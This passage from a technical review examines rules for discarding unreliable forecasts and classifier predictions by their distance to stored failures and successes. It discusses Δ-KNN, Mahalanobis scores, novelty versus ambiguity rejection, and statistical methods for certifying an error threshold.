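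De Paepe and colleagues subtract this estimate from the squared distance, using the larger of the two sequences' standard deviations. The user has to supply only the size of the noise. The team tested the correction on a sine wave with ten consecutive values raised by 0.5. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the uncorrected search rated six flat stretches of the wave as the most unusual. With the correction, the altered part again ranked as the most unusual. The correction became unreliable when the noise's standard deviation reached 0.25, half the size of the alteration.

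Stretching in time is harder to correct. Euclidean distance compares two series position by position, and *The Influence of Global Constraints on Similarity Measures for Time-Series Databases* (2011) notes that this makes similar series look less similar than they are. For example, the pattern (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) has two spikes three steps apart. If the same spikes occur four steps apart in a long run of zeros, the closest six-value window contains only one of them, at a distance of 2.10. *Matrix Profile Goes MAD* (Linardi, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a washing machine whose power signature takes longer on a cold day because the water needs more heating.

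Several methods allow for stretching:

- Dynamic time warping lets one value pair with several neighbouring values in the other sequence, usually within a limit.
- Uniform scaling stretches the shorter sequence by every allowed amount and keeps the best result.
- Dilation, which Guillaume and colleagues use, spaces out the pattern's values so that they fall on every second or every fourth time step, for example.

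All of them give a pattern more ways to fit, and therefore more ways to fit by accident.

Patterns of different lengths cannot share one raw distance threshold. At a correlation of 0.8, a pattern of 16 values is at distance 2.53 and a pattern of 64 values is at 5.06, so a rule that compared raw distances would favour the shorter one. Linardi and colleagues multiply the distance by $\sqrt{1/q}$, where $q$ is the pattern's length, which gives 0.63 in both cases. They also show that dividing by $q$ instead strongly favours long patterns.

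Equal correlations are still not equally surprising, as the random windows above show. *Ranking and significance of variable-length similarity-based time series motifs* (2015) raises this problem with a best match of 0.202 at length 30 and another of 0.219 at length 40. Typical distances between randomly chosen segments varied with length even after a correction for it. A practical solution is to measure each pattern's distance to many ordinary validation windows and express a new distance to that pattern as a percentile of those. The shapelet rule avoids the problem within one dataset because all its patterns have the same length, but its distances on different datasets are not directly comparable.

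### Distances between feature vectors

Work on classifiers usually measures distance between feature vectors, often taken from the network's last or second-to-last layer. Write $\phi(x)$ for the feature vector of input $x$. The simplest distance is to the nearest centroid, meaning the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of a class $c$:

$$D_{\text{cen}}(x) = \min_c \|\phi(x)-\mu_c\|_2$$

This treats every class as a round cloud of points with the same spread in all directions. Features rarely behave like that, since some vary much more than others and many vary together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, give the common version, in which all classes share one matrix. In squared form it is

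$$D_{\text{Mah}}^2(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a class is centred on (0, 0) and its two features are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are at the same Euclidean distance from the centroid, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 3, because a deviation of 3 is ordinary for the first feature and rare for the second.

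This measure assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, an ellipse in two dimensions, and that all the clouds have the same size and orientation. Like the matrix of feature weights in LVQ, the covariance matrix needs a lot of data. With fewer examples than features it has no inverse, so a user with a few dozen failures would first have to reduce the number of features or simplify the matrix.

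The nearest-neighbour distance assumes no particular shape. It is the distance to the $k$-th closest stored example:

$$D_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_{(k)})\|_2$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is that example. If the stored examples form a ring, their average lies in the empty middle. An input there has a centroid distance of 0, although nothing like it is in the store, while its nearest-neighbour distance is large. With $k=1$, a single mislabelled or freakish example can determine the result. A larger $k$ is more stable but can overlook a small group of genuine examples. Heng and Soh average the logarithms of the distances to the $k$ closest examples instead of using only the $k$-th, which improved their results. What this distance does assume is that the store is dense enough for "close" to mean something, which is doubtful for rare failures.

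### Raw inputs or internal features

The shapelet rule compares raw values, so its distances can be computed without access to the model's layers. They stay the same when the provider of an online service replaces the model, although the list of failures may then be out of date. A person can also view the pattern and the window on one chart.

Raw distance ignores how the model processes the input. This is a severe problem for images, because moving an object a few pixels changes many pixel values but usually not the classification. The problem is smaller for time series, because sliding the pattern along the series accounts for shifts in time and z-normalisation removes differences in level. But two windows with the same steep fall may still differ in a weekly cycle that the forecaster relies on, and the distance to a short pattern would not reflect that difference.

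A model's features reflect what it has learned to distinguish, including combinations of trend, cycle and noise that no single short pattern describes, but they omit what it has learned to ignore. If the model maps a familiar kind of input and an unfamiliar one to nearly the same vector, no distance computed from that vector can separate them. A forecaster that rescales its context may also remove the level of the series before the first layer, so a rule that needs the level would have to get it from the raw data.

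Extracting features requires access to the model's layers, which is possible for models with public weights, such as TTM. Tomar and colleagues fine-tuned only TTM's output layers, so features stored from the rest of the network would have remained usable after fine-tuning, and only their failure labels would have needed updating. Their paper includes no comparison with feature distances.

### Showing the match to a person

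Tomar and colleagues say matched shapelets give "a visual insight into the selection process". They plot several matches but do not test whether the plots help anyone judge a forecast.

The closest evidence comes from image classification. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 English speakers to judge a network's classifications of handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Each participant saw 36 digits, half of them misclassified, with three training examples beside each. One group saw nearest neighbours chosen using the network's features, while the other saw examples of the predicted class that resembled the class's typical image in the regions most important for recognising that class.

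The group with typical examples judged 70% of the readings correctly and took 12.9 seconds per item, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds for the group with nearest neighbours. The benefit came from the misread digits, which participants rated 2.49 on a five-point scale of correctness with typical examples and 2.83 with nearest neighbours. Their ratings of correct readings were almost identical. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how helpful they found the examples.

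The typical examples were more useful to show than the nearest neighbours, even though they were further from the digit. A misread digit's nearest neighbour may be odd in the same way, which makes the mistake look reasonable, while a typical example makes the mismatch obvious.

But no group judged the digits without examples, so the study can't show whether seeing matches helps, only that some matches help more than others. It also used a single set of clean, centred images. Judging forecasts is a different task, because the outcome isn't known when the forecast arrives, and a failure pattern shows the user what went wrong before instead of what a good case looks like. A test for forecasts would need three groups: one that sees only the chart, one that also sees the matched failure, and one that also sees a typical success. It would count how many bad forecasts each group rejected and how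 many good ones it kept.

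## Close to past failures or far from past successes

The shapelet rule discards an input that lies close to a past failure (the failure rule). Many rules for classifiers instead discard an input that lies far from the examples the model classified correctly (the success rule). In practice, the success rule usually stores the whole training set, including the few examples that the model got wrong.

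### Four kinds of input

Suppose a grid operator has stored a demand forecaster's past successes and failures. A new week can resemble the successes, the failures, both or neither:

| New week | Close to a success | Close to a failure | Failure rule | Success rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary working week | Yes | No | Accept | Accept |
| Week with a public holiday | No | Yes | Discard | Discard |
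| Warm spell that may become a heatwave | Yes | Yes | Discard | Accept |
| Rolling blackouts, absent from the store | No | No | Accept | Discard |

The rules disagree on the last two weeks. For the warm spell, the right decision depends on how often such weeks led to bad forecasts. For the blackouts, the failure rule not only mistakenly accepts the forecast but ranks it among the safest, because it treats a larger distance from past failures as higher confidence, even when a week is unlike anything in the store. With a fixed drop percentage, that forecast would be one of the last dropped.

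The success rule discards the blackout forecast, but it also discards unfamiliar inputs that the model could have handled. This is a drawback for pretrained forecasters, which people use because they often work on unfamiliar series.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for discarding a prediction, ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model has not captured the true relationship between input and outcome. The outcome may be partly random given the available features, or the model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve. More data of the same kind would not help in either case. Novelty rejection applies to inputs too dissimilar to the training examples, for instance because a sensor broke or conditions drifted.

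According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a rule separate from the predictor typically rejects only novel inputs, because it has no information about the predictor's mistakes. The shapelet rule is an exception because it takes its patterns from the model's own errors. It can therefore catch some ambiguous inputs, but it accepts novel ones.

### Why resemblance to failures is not enough

Suppose 10% of forecasts fail and a certain pattern occurs in 60% of the failures. Whether it makes a good failure pattern depends on how often it occurs in successes. Out of 1,000 windows, 100 fail and 900 succeed:

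| | Pattern in 50% of successes | Pattern in 5% of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with the pattern | 60 | 60 |
| Successes with the pattern | 450 | 45 |
| All windows with the pattern | 510 | 105 |
| Failure rate among them | 60/510 = 11.8% | 60/105 = 57.1% |
| Failure rate among the rest | 40/490 = 8.2% | 40/895 = 4.5% |

Discarding the forecasts with the common pattern removes half of all forecasts but lowers the failure rate only from 10% to 8.2%. Discarding those with the rarer pattern removes about a tenth of all forecasts and cuts the failure rate by more than half. If the pattern occurred in 70% of successes, discarding the forecasts with it would raise the failure rate among the remaining forecasts to 12.9%.

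Bayes' rule gives the same figures in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{pattern})}{P(\text{succeed} \mid \text{pattern})} = \frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{fail})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{succeed})} \times \frac{P(\text{fail})}{P(\text{succeed})}$$

The last fraction, the prior odds of failure, is 1/9. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the common pattern and 0.6/0.05 = 12 for the rarer one. Multiplying each ratio by 1/9 gives odds of failure of 0.13 and 1.33, or probabilities of 11.8% and 57.1%.

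Learning patterns from failures alone favors a large numerator in the likelihood ratio but does nothing to keep the denominator small. How often a discard is correct also depends on the overall failure rate. If only 2% of forecasts failed, windows with the rarer pattern would fail 19.7% of the time, and about four out of five discards would remove a good forecast. But the overall rate is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which inputs the rule should discard first.

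### The Neyman–Pearson argument

Heng and Soh generalise this from a single pattern to every input. Their argument has five steps:

1. Each prediction is either correct or wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs among the correct predictions and $p_w(x)$ their density among the wrong ones.
2. Both densities are positive over the same range of inputs.
3. A rule can make two kinds of mistake, discarding correct predictions and accepting wrong ones. In 1933, Neyman and Pearson proved that, among all rules that discard the same share of correct predictions, the one that accepts the fewest wrong ones accepts $x$ whenever $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ is at least some threshold.
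4. This rule also has the lowest selective risk at its coverage. A rival with the same coverage and fewer wrong predictions would have to accept more correct ones. It would then be better on both counts, which the lemma rules out.
5. Only the ranking matters, so any score that always increases with the ratio is equally good.

The mathematics is sound, but two of the premises fit forecasts poorly. One is the division of predictions into correct and wrong, which, like AUROC, ignores the size of the error. Suppose one window has a 20% chance of an error of 10, another has a 10% chance of an error of 50, and the error is otherwise 1 in both. The ratio ranks the first window as more suspect, although its expected error is 2.8 and the second's is 5.9. Ranking by expected error is better for a user who cares about mean squared error.

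The other difficulty is that a rule has to estimate $p_c$ and $p_w$ from stored examples, although these densities describe the inputs the model meets in use. Heng and Soh count it as an advantage that the densities cover inputs in use, since they then include shifted inputs without special treatment. But for an input far from every stored success and failure, both estimates are close to zero and their ratio is mostly noise.

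Heng and Soh also show when common classifier scores follow the ratio. Softmax confidence does so if it is calibrated, meaning that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Another score, the gap between the top two logits (the raw class scores that softmax converts into probabilities), equals $\log(p_1/p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities. If the probabilities are calibrated, this is exactly the log odds of being correct when there are two classes. With more classes, it is a good approximation only if the remaining classes have little total probability.

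For example, a classifier might assign probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to one image, and 0.40 and six times 0.10 to another. If these probabilities are calibrated, the first prediction is more likely to be correct, but the second ranks higher by the gap between the two largest logits, which is 0.11 for the first and 1.39 for the second. The gap still has a practical advantage over softmax confidence, because its ranking stays the same when all logits are divided by one constant, a standard correction for overconfidence that can change the ranking by softmax confidence.

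*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes that Heng and Soh state the condition for the gap but give no test of whether a model meets it. It also shows that a later conversion can remove the gap. When the diagnostic program LIRICAL converts its likelihood ratios for rare diseases into probabilities, the difference between the top two becomes numerically zero in 28.0% of cases, although the ranking of diseases stays the same.

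### Δ-KNN and Δ-MDS

To estimate the ratio from distances, Heng and Soh run the frozen classifier over labelled training data and split the feature vectors into two groups, correct and wrong. Their nearest-neighbour score, Δ-KNN, is

$$s_{\Delta\text{KNN}}(x) = \log v_k(x) - \log u_k(x)$$

where $u_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th closest correct example and $v_k$ the distance to the $k$-th closest wrong one. The score is high when correct examples are close and wrong ones are far away.

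The link to density is simple. If the $k$-th of $N_c$ correct examples lies at distance $u_k$, then $k$ of them fit in a ball of that radius, so the density is roughly $k/(N_c V_d u_k^d)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $V_d$ the volume of a ball of radius 1. Doing the same for the $N_w$ wrong examples and dividing gives

$$\frac{\hat p_c(x)}{\hat p_w(x)} = \frac{N_w}{N_c}\left(\frac{v_k(x)}{u_k(x)}\right)^d$$

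Since $N_w/N_c$ and $d$ are the same for every input, Δ-KNN ranks inputs by the estimated ratio. By the theorem, this estimate converges to the true ratio if both densities are continuous and bounded away from zero, and $k$ grows without limit while $k/N_c$ and $k/N_w$ shrink to zero.

No real dataset is in that limit, as Heng and Soh acknowledge. They use $k = 25$. In a store of 30 failures, the 25th closest is nearly the furthest, so $v_k$ reflects the distance to the failures as a whole more than the density around the input. High dimension also makes the estimated odds of a correct prediction extreme. If correct and wrong predictions occur in the store in the same proportions as in use, these odds are $(v_k/u_k)^d$, where $d$ is the number of features. With two features, the odds are a believable 4 to 1 when $v_k$ is twice $u_k$. With 1,000 features, they reach about 21,000 to 1 when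 $v_k$ is only 1% larger than $u_k$. The score may still rank inputs usefully, but a probability calculated from it would be unreliable.

Δ-MDS uses the squared Mahalanobis distance instead. For each class $i$, it stores the average feature vector of the correctly classified examples, $\mu_i^c$, and that of the misclassified ones, $\mu_i^w$. Each group has one covariance matrix, $\Sigma^c$ or $\Sigma^w$:

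$$s_{\Delta\text{MDS}}(x) = \min_i D^2(x;\mu_i^w,\Sigma^w) - \min_i D^2(x;\mu_i^c,\Sigma^c)$$

If the features in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, the log density is minus half the squared distance plus a constant, so the difference between the two squared distances ranks inputs by the ratio of the two densities. The proof treats each group as a single Gaussian, but with 1,000 classes each group is a mixture of 1,000 Gaussians, and using only the closest one is an approximation. Computing the score also requires enough misclassified examples to estimate their averages, and an accurate classifier may have almost none in some classes.

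Neither score deals reliably with an input that resembles nothing in the store. Δ-KNN is 0.02 when the two distances are 1 and 1.02, and also when they are 100 and 102, so a novel input gets about the same score as a borderline one. Under Δ-MDS, the result depends on which group is more spread out. For example, with one feature and both groups centred on 0, the standard deviation might be 1 for correct predictions and 2 for wrong ones. An input at 10 then scores 25 − 100 = −75, and the rule discards it. With the standard deviations swapped, it would score +75 and count as extremely safe.

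Heng and Soh also add either distance score to the logit gap, weighted so that both have a similar magnitude. If both scores were optimal, they would rank all inputs identically, and adding them would not change the ranking. Heng and Soh prove that the sum is optimal if the true densities have the form of a weighted product of the densities behind the two scores. There is no independent reason to expect this, so the argument for combining the scores has to come from experiments.

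### Results on images and reviews

The main experiments use two large image models, EVA and a version of CLIP called DFN. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class. EVA is a conventional supervised classifier. Heng and Soh added ResNet-50, an older and smaller network trained only on ImageNet, to check that the results did not depend on large-scale pretraining. All three models classify ImageNet photographs into up to 1,000 classes.

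Six further image sets contain the same kinds of object under different conditions:

- ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.
- ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles and in odd places.
- ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortion, here at the highest level.

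Heng and Soh mixed each shifted set with ordinary ImageNet pictures for testing. They tested EVA and ResNet-50 only on the four sets that cover all 1,000 classes: ImageNet itself, V2, Sketch and C. For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on Amazon reviews, and used both an ordinary and a shifted test set. The table gives AURC × 100, where lower is better:

| Score | CLIP, 7 sets | EVA, 4 sets | ResNet-50, 4 sets | Reviews | Reviews, shifted |
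|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 8.43 | 5.43 | 16.5 | 12.2 | 13.9 |
| Logit gap | 5.67 | 4.11 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 14.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 11.3 | 5.60 | 39.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
| KNN | 9.83 | 5.56 | 36.4 | 19.4 | 21.3 |
| Δ-MDS | 6.50 | 4.18 | 21.1 | 12.7 | 14.4 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.89 | 4.31 | 25.3 | 12.4 | 14.2 |
| Δ-MDS + logit gap | 5.12 | 3.86 | 15.8 | 12.2 | 13.9 |
| Δ-KNN + logit gap | 5.01 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 13.8 |

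Separating correct from wrong examples helps in every case. On CLIP, it lowers the nearest-neighbour AURC by 40%, from 9.83 to 5.89. This is the best evidence that a store of failures adds information to a store of familiar examples. Comparing an input with both groups could improve the ranking even if the features were far from Gaussian, so the gain doesn't justify Heng and Soh's inference that their theoretical assumptions hold well in practice.

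On average, neither distance score beats the logit gap on any of the image models, and the logit gap needs no stored examples. Δ-KNN beat the logit gap on three of CLIP's seven sets, including ordinary ImageNet (4.60 against 4.83), but lost clearly on renditions (1.42 against 0.81), possibly because the stored examples are photographs and a painting may be far from both groups.

The combinations do best on all three image models. On CLIP, adding Δ-KNN to the gap lowers the AURC from 5.67 to 5.01, while adding softmax confidence lowers it only to 5.61. Combining the two distance scores gives 6.16, worse than Δ-KNN alone. Distance therefore seems to contain information about errors that the logits lack. Δ-KNN alone does only slightly worse (6.03) without averaging over neighbours.

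Distance performs much worse with ResNet-50. On a normalised scale where 0 is perfect hindsight and 1 is random discarding, KNN scores 0.94. The Mahalanobis distance scores 1.19 on sketches and 1.23 on corrupted images, both worse than random. Δ-KNN and Δ-MDS are also clearly worse than the gap, and the best combination improves on it by only 0.4. Heng and Soh's claim that their methods perform best here too is true only of the combinations. The stored examples are the images that ResNet-50 learned from, so training may have removed many of the informative errors. This can be only part of the explanation, because EVA also learned from ImageNet and has no such problem.

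On the reviews, adding Δ-MDS to softmax confidence gave the best result, 11.9 on the ordinary test set and 13.6 on the shifted one. Softmax confidence alone was only 0.3 worse on each.

To choose between whole systems, Heng and Soh compare EVA's best AURC of 3.86 with CLIP's 5.01, but EVA's figure covers four sets and CLIP's covers seven. CLIP scores 6.43 on EVA's four sets, so EVA's lead is larger than they report. Part of that lead comes from the classifier, because EVA's accuracy on ImageNet is 84.33% and CLIP's is 80.39%.

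A separate test added pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as scenes and unfamiliar species, so any answer would be wrong. Distance did better on these unfamiliar inputs. With CLIP, Δ-KNN averaged 9.09, the gap 9.73 and the combination 8.31. With EVA, even the plain Mahalanobis distance (6.60) narrowly beat the gap (6.80), while Δ-MDS reached 5.70 and did not improve with the combination.

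Heng and Soh also repeated the CLIP test on ordinary ImageNet with smaller stores:

| Share of labelled examples | Δ-KNN + logit gap | Δ-MDS + logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.98 | 4.13 |
| 50% | 3.98 | 4.14 |
| 10% | 4.17 | 4.19 |
| 1% | 4.58 | 10.5 |
| 0.1% | 4.81 | Not possible |

Heng and Soh describe Δ-KNN as especially robust and recommend the combination whenever even a few labels are available. But the gap alone scores 4.83, so storing 0.1% of the training examples adds almost nothing. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and CLIP misclassifies roughly a fifth, so a 0.1% store would contain about 250 failures. At 1%, with about 2,500 failures, the combination achieves less than a third of its full improvement. Time series forecasting, which Heng and Soh name as a direction for future work, would be a hard test for their method because a forecaster's validation data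 may contain only a few dozen overlapping failures.

### Relative similarity

Prototype classifiers have a similar score that needs very little storage. Artelt and colleagues define relative similarity, or RelSim, as

$$r_{\text{RelSim}}(x) = \frac{d^- - d^+}{d^- + d^+}$$

where $d^+$ is the squared distance to the closest prototype and $d^-$ the squared distance to the closest prototype of any other class. It has the same form as the LVQ training objective with the sign reversed, except that the classifier's own answer replaces the true class.

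Suppose one class has its prototype at 0 and another at 2 on a line. Artelt and colleagues also describe a certainty score based on the distance to the boundary between the classes, which for these prototypes is $|d^+ - d^-|/8$:

| Input | $d^+$ | $d^-$ | RelSim | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 100 | 144 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| −100 | 10,000 | 10,404 | 0.02 | 50.5 |

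RelSim is low both on the border between the classes and far from every prototype, so one threshold can discard ambiguous and novel inputs. The boundary score keeps rising as an input moves away from the border, so novel inputs can be trusted wrongly, as the blackouts were under the failure rule.

RelSim increases with the ratio $d^-/d^+$, just as Δ-KNN increases with $v_k/u_k$. If a user stored prototypes of successes and failures and always used the distance to the failure prototype as $d^-$, RelSim would rank inputs exactly as Δ-KNN does with $k=1$ on the same prototypes. RelSim normally compares classes instead, so it is low when an input could belong to either of two classes, and it uses no record of where the classifier went wrong.

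Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, tested RelSim on two overlapping artificial classes with known true probabilities. RelSim performed close to the best possible rule down to about 80% coverage and fell behind it at lower coverage. It needed no extra storage or computation, because a prototype classifier already calculates the distances. A frozen forecaster does not calculate them, so the user would have to learn and store the prototypes separately.

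They also used data on 147 adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. As the rule became very strict, accuracy among the accepted cases rose while precision and recall fell. Precision is the share of positive diagnoses that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives the classifier finds. When one class is rare, a selection rule can raise overall accuracy while doing worse on the cases that matter most.

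*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposes a trust score that applies a similar comparison to any classifier. The score compares an input's distance to examples of the predicted class with its distance to examples of the nearest other class, which measures whether a nearest-neighbour classifier would agree with the prediction. Jiang and colleagues found that the score consistently outperformed the classifier's own confidence, but Heng and Soh report that later work found it ineffective on high-dimensional images.

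### Separate tests for ambiguity and novelty

A score that is low for both ambiguous and novel inputs can't indicate which problem an input has. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) shows that the best rule for discarding inputs from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data is a linear combination of two numbers, the classifier's expected error if the input is familiar and the likelihood ratio between familiar and unfamiliar data. The rule may therefore discard an input that is moderately ambiguous and moderately unfamiliar, even if neither number alone would justify it.

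*Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting Under Future Uncertainty* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) applies two separate thresholds to forecasts. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each window of the time series into a short vector and reconstruct the window from that vector. If the vector's Mahalanobis distance from the average training vector is too large, the method discards the window as novel. Otherwise, it estimates the variance of the forecast error and discards the window as ambiguous if the variance is too high.

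The ambiguity test is hard to reproduce from their description. Their variance formula gives one value for a whole set of training errors, but a selection rule needs a separate value for each new window. They assume that the model's uncertainty "or other internal metrics" can provide it. In deriving the threshold, they also equate the error variance with the squared standard error, which by their definition is smaller by a factor of the sample size.

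They tested three forecasters (TimeXer, PAttn and Autoformer) on five datasets and discarded 10% of the forecasts. These are the mean absolute errors they report for TimeXer:

| Dataset and horizon | All forecasts | After discarding 10% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2, 96 steps | 0.1686 | 0.1438 | 14.7% |
| ETTm2, 720 steps | 0.3952 | 0.3473 | 12.1% |
| ETTh1, 96 steps | 0.3942 | 0.3897 | 1.1% |
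| ETTh1, 336 steps | 0.4837 | 0.4507 | 6.8% |
| ETTh2, 96 steps | 0.2888 | 0.2806 | 2.8% |
| Weather, 96 steps | 0.1654 | 0.1593 | 3.7% |
| Exchange rates, 192 steps | 0.1827 | 0.1813 | 0.8% |

The ETT datasets record electricity transformer temperatures. Feng and colleagues describe the gains on ETTh2 as substantial and those on ETTm2 as more modest, but the gains they report are larger on ETTm2. The absolute and squared errors they report are also nearly identical throughout, which is unusual, so the percentage changes are safer to use than the raw error values.

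They don't report a measured baseline for random discarding. They argue that their rule can't do worse than random discarding, but to prove this they assume that it is at least as selective. The improvement on exchange rates is small enough that such a baseline would matter.

Feng and colleagues also tested each part alone. On ETTm2 with a horizon of 192, the novelty test reduced TimeXer's error from 0.2341 to 0.2234, the ambiguity test to 0.2080, and both together to 0.2005. They don't say how many forecasts each version discarded. If the combined rule discarded more, some of its advantage comes from lower coverage.

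The strongest evidence for the method is how the error on ETTm2 changes as the rule discards more forecasts. At a horizon of 96, the error falls from 0.1686 to 0.1590 after 2% are discarded, to 0.1438 after 10% and to 0.1374 after 16%. The first 2% of forecasts discarded must therefore have had an average error of about 0.64, nearly four times the overall average. Those discarded as the share rose from 12% to 16% averaged about 0.21, only slightly worse than a typical forecast.

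## Setting the threshold

A distance ranks inputs from most to least suspect, and the distance threshold determines where the discarding stops. A user can set it in four ways:

| Method | What the user chooses | Data needed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop percentage | A share to discard | Every input in the batch | The rule discards exactly that share of the batch |
| Validation quantile | A quantile of the validation distances | Validation inputs | The distance stays fixed, but the share discarded can vary |
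| Target coverage | A minimum coverage and a confidence level | Separate calibration inputs | Coverage on similar new inputs reaches the minimum, at that confidence |
| Target error | A maximum error and a confidence level | Separate calibration inputs and their outcomes | Selective risk on similar new inputs stays below the maximum, at that confidence |

Setting the threshold by a target error is the only method that gives information about the accuracy of the accepted predictions. The other methods control how many predictions the rule discards, and would do so even if distance were unrelated to error. The target-error method is also the only one that may yield no threshold, because the evidence may be too weak to support any.

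### From a ranking to a fixed distance

Tomar and colleagues compute the distances for the whole test set, sort them and discard the closest 20%. This doesn't leak test outcomes, because the sorting doesn't use them. But in live use the windows arrive one at a time, and whether Monday's window is among the year's closest 20% depends on windows that haven't arrived yet.

A fixed distance solves this. The user computes each calibration window's distance to its closest failure pattern, finds the value that 20% of the windows do not exceed, and from then on discards any new window at or below that value. Suppose it is 4.0, and the next two months bring ten windows each:

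| Month | Distances | Discarded by ranking each month | Discarded at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5.0, 5.3, 5.6, 6.0, 6.1, 6.4, 6.9, 7.2, 7.5, 8.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bad | 2.5, 2.9, 3.3, 3.6, 3.9, 4.8, 5.1, 5.7, 6.2, 7.0 | 2 | 5 |

Ranking discards two forecasts in the calm month, although neither window is especially close to a failure pattern. In the bad month, it keeps three forecasts whose windows are especially close to one. The result also depends on which forecasts the user ranks together. If the user ranked both months as one batch, all four discards would come from the bad month.

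Dropping a fixed percentage still makes sense when a human planner has time to review only a fifth of the forecasts, because a fixed distance threshold could send the planner half of them in a bad month. A compromise is to recompute the quantile from, say, the latest 500 windows. This works on live forecasts and keeps the workload fairly steady, but in a long bad period the threshold adapts to the bad windows and the rule goes back to discarding only a fifth.

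The fixed distance has to be set separately for each dataset. In the examples Tomar and colleagues plot, the rule discarded an ETTh1 window at a distance of 5.47 and kept a Traffic window at 2.18.

To reach a target coverage, the user also has to allow for chance in the calibration set. With 100 independent calibration windows and the threshold at the 20th smallest distance, the rule discards 20/101, or 19.8%, of new windows on average, but the true share for any one calibration set typically differs from that by about 4 percentage points. A user who wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 80% would have to lower the threshold to the 14th smallest distance. With 1,000 windows, the typical deviation falls to about 1.3 points.

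*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira et al., 2026) ties a threshold to coverage without using distances. Its metamodel uses features of the recent values to predict the percentile at which a forecast's error will fall within its own series. The rule discards a forecast if the predicted percentile is at least $q$, and Inácio and colleagues say this gives a coverage of about $q$. That would follow if the predicted percentiles were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but regression predictions tend to bunch towards the middle, so a $q$ of 0.8 may accept well over 80% of forecasts. They mention that part of the data can be reserved for setting $q$, which would correct this. Like the shapelet rule, their method uses only the context window, so it can discard a forecast before the model computes it.

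### Certifying an error rate

To set the threshold for a target error, the user first labels each calibration prediction as correct or wrong. For forecasts, this requires a limit on the acceptable error, which can differ from the error cut-off used to learn the patterns.

A single threshold, fixed before anyone looks at the calibration outcomes, accepts $m$ calibration examples, of which $k$ are wrong. The unknown $r$ is the error rate among all inputs the threshold would accept. If the examples are independent, $k$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $r$. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a short proof, which starts from the fact that each example is either discarded, accepted and correct, or accepted and wrong. Given the number of accepted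 examples, each is wrong with probability $r$, independently of the others.

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound $U$ is the error rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer errors would have only a small probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}U^i(1-U)^{m-i}=\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, $U$ is at least as large as the true rate $r$ in at least 95% of calibration sets.

If there are no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-U)^m = \delta$. Certifying an error rate of 5% then requires $0.95^m \le 0.05$. Since $0.95^{58}$ is 0.0510 and $0.95^{59}$ is 0.0485, the smallest sufficient sample is 59 accepted examples. One error raises the requirement to 93, two errors to 124, and five to 208.

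This covers one threshold, but users normally try several and keep the best. Suppose 20 rules each have a true error rate just above 5% and up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the rules were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be as high as 64%. Thresholds on the same score are strongly correlated, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds with uncorrected bounds and therefore claims no overall guarantee.

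The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of rules. The probability that any of the bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so the total stays at or below 5%. These are the smallest error-free samples that certify a target at 95% confidence:

| Target error | 1 rule | 21 rules | 315 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 58 | 84 |
| 5% | 59 | 118 | 171 |
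| 1% | 299 | 602 | 871 |

Trying 315 rules instead of one roughly triples the sample size needed. That size grows only logarithmically with the number of rules, so the target affects it more.

The user then selects the rule with the highest coverage among those whose bound meets the target. Searching the whole list does not invalidate the selected rule's bound, because all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

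A search that tries fewer thresholds needs a smaller correction. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) describes a 2017 algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that sorts the $n$ calibration examples by confidence and runs a binary search, which tests at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ thresholds. With 1,000 calibration examples, that is 10 thresholds, and a sample with no errors must contain at least 104 examples to meet a 5% target.

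### An audit with 315 rules

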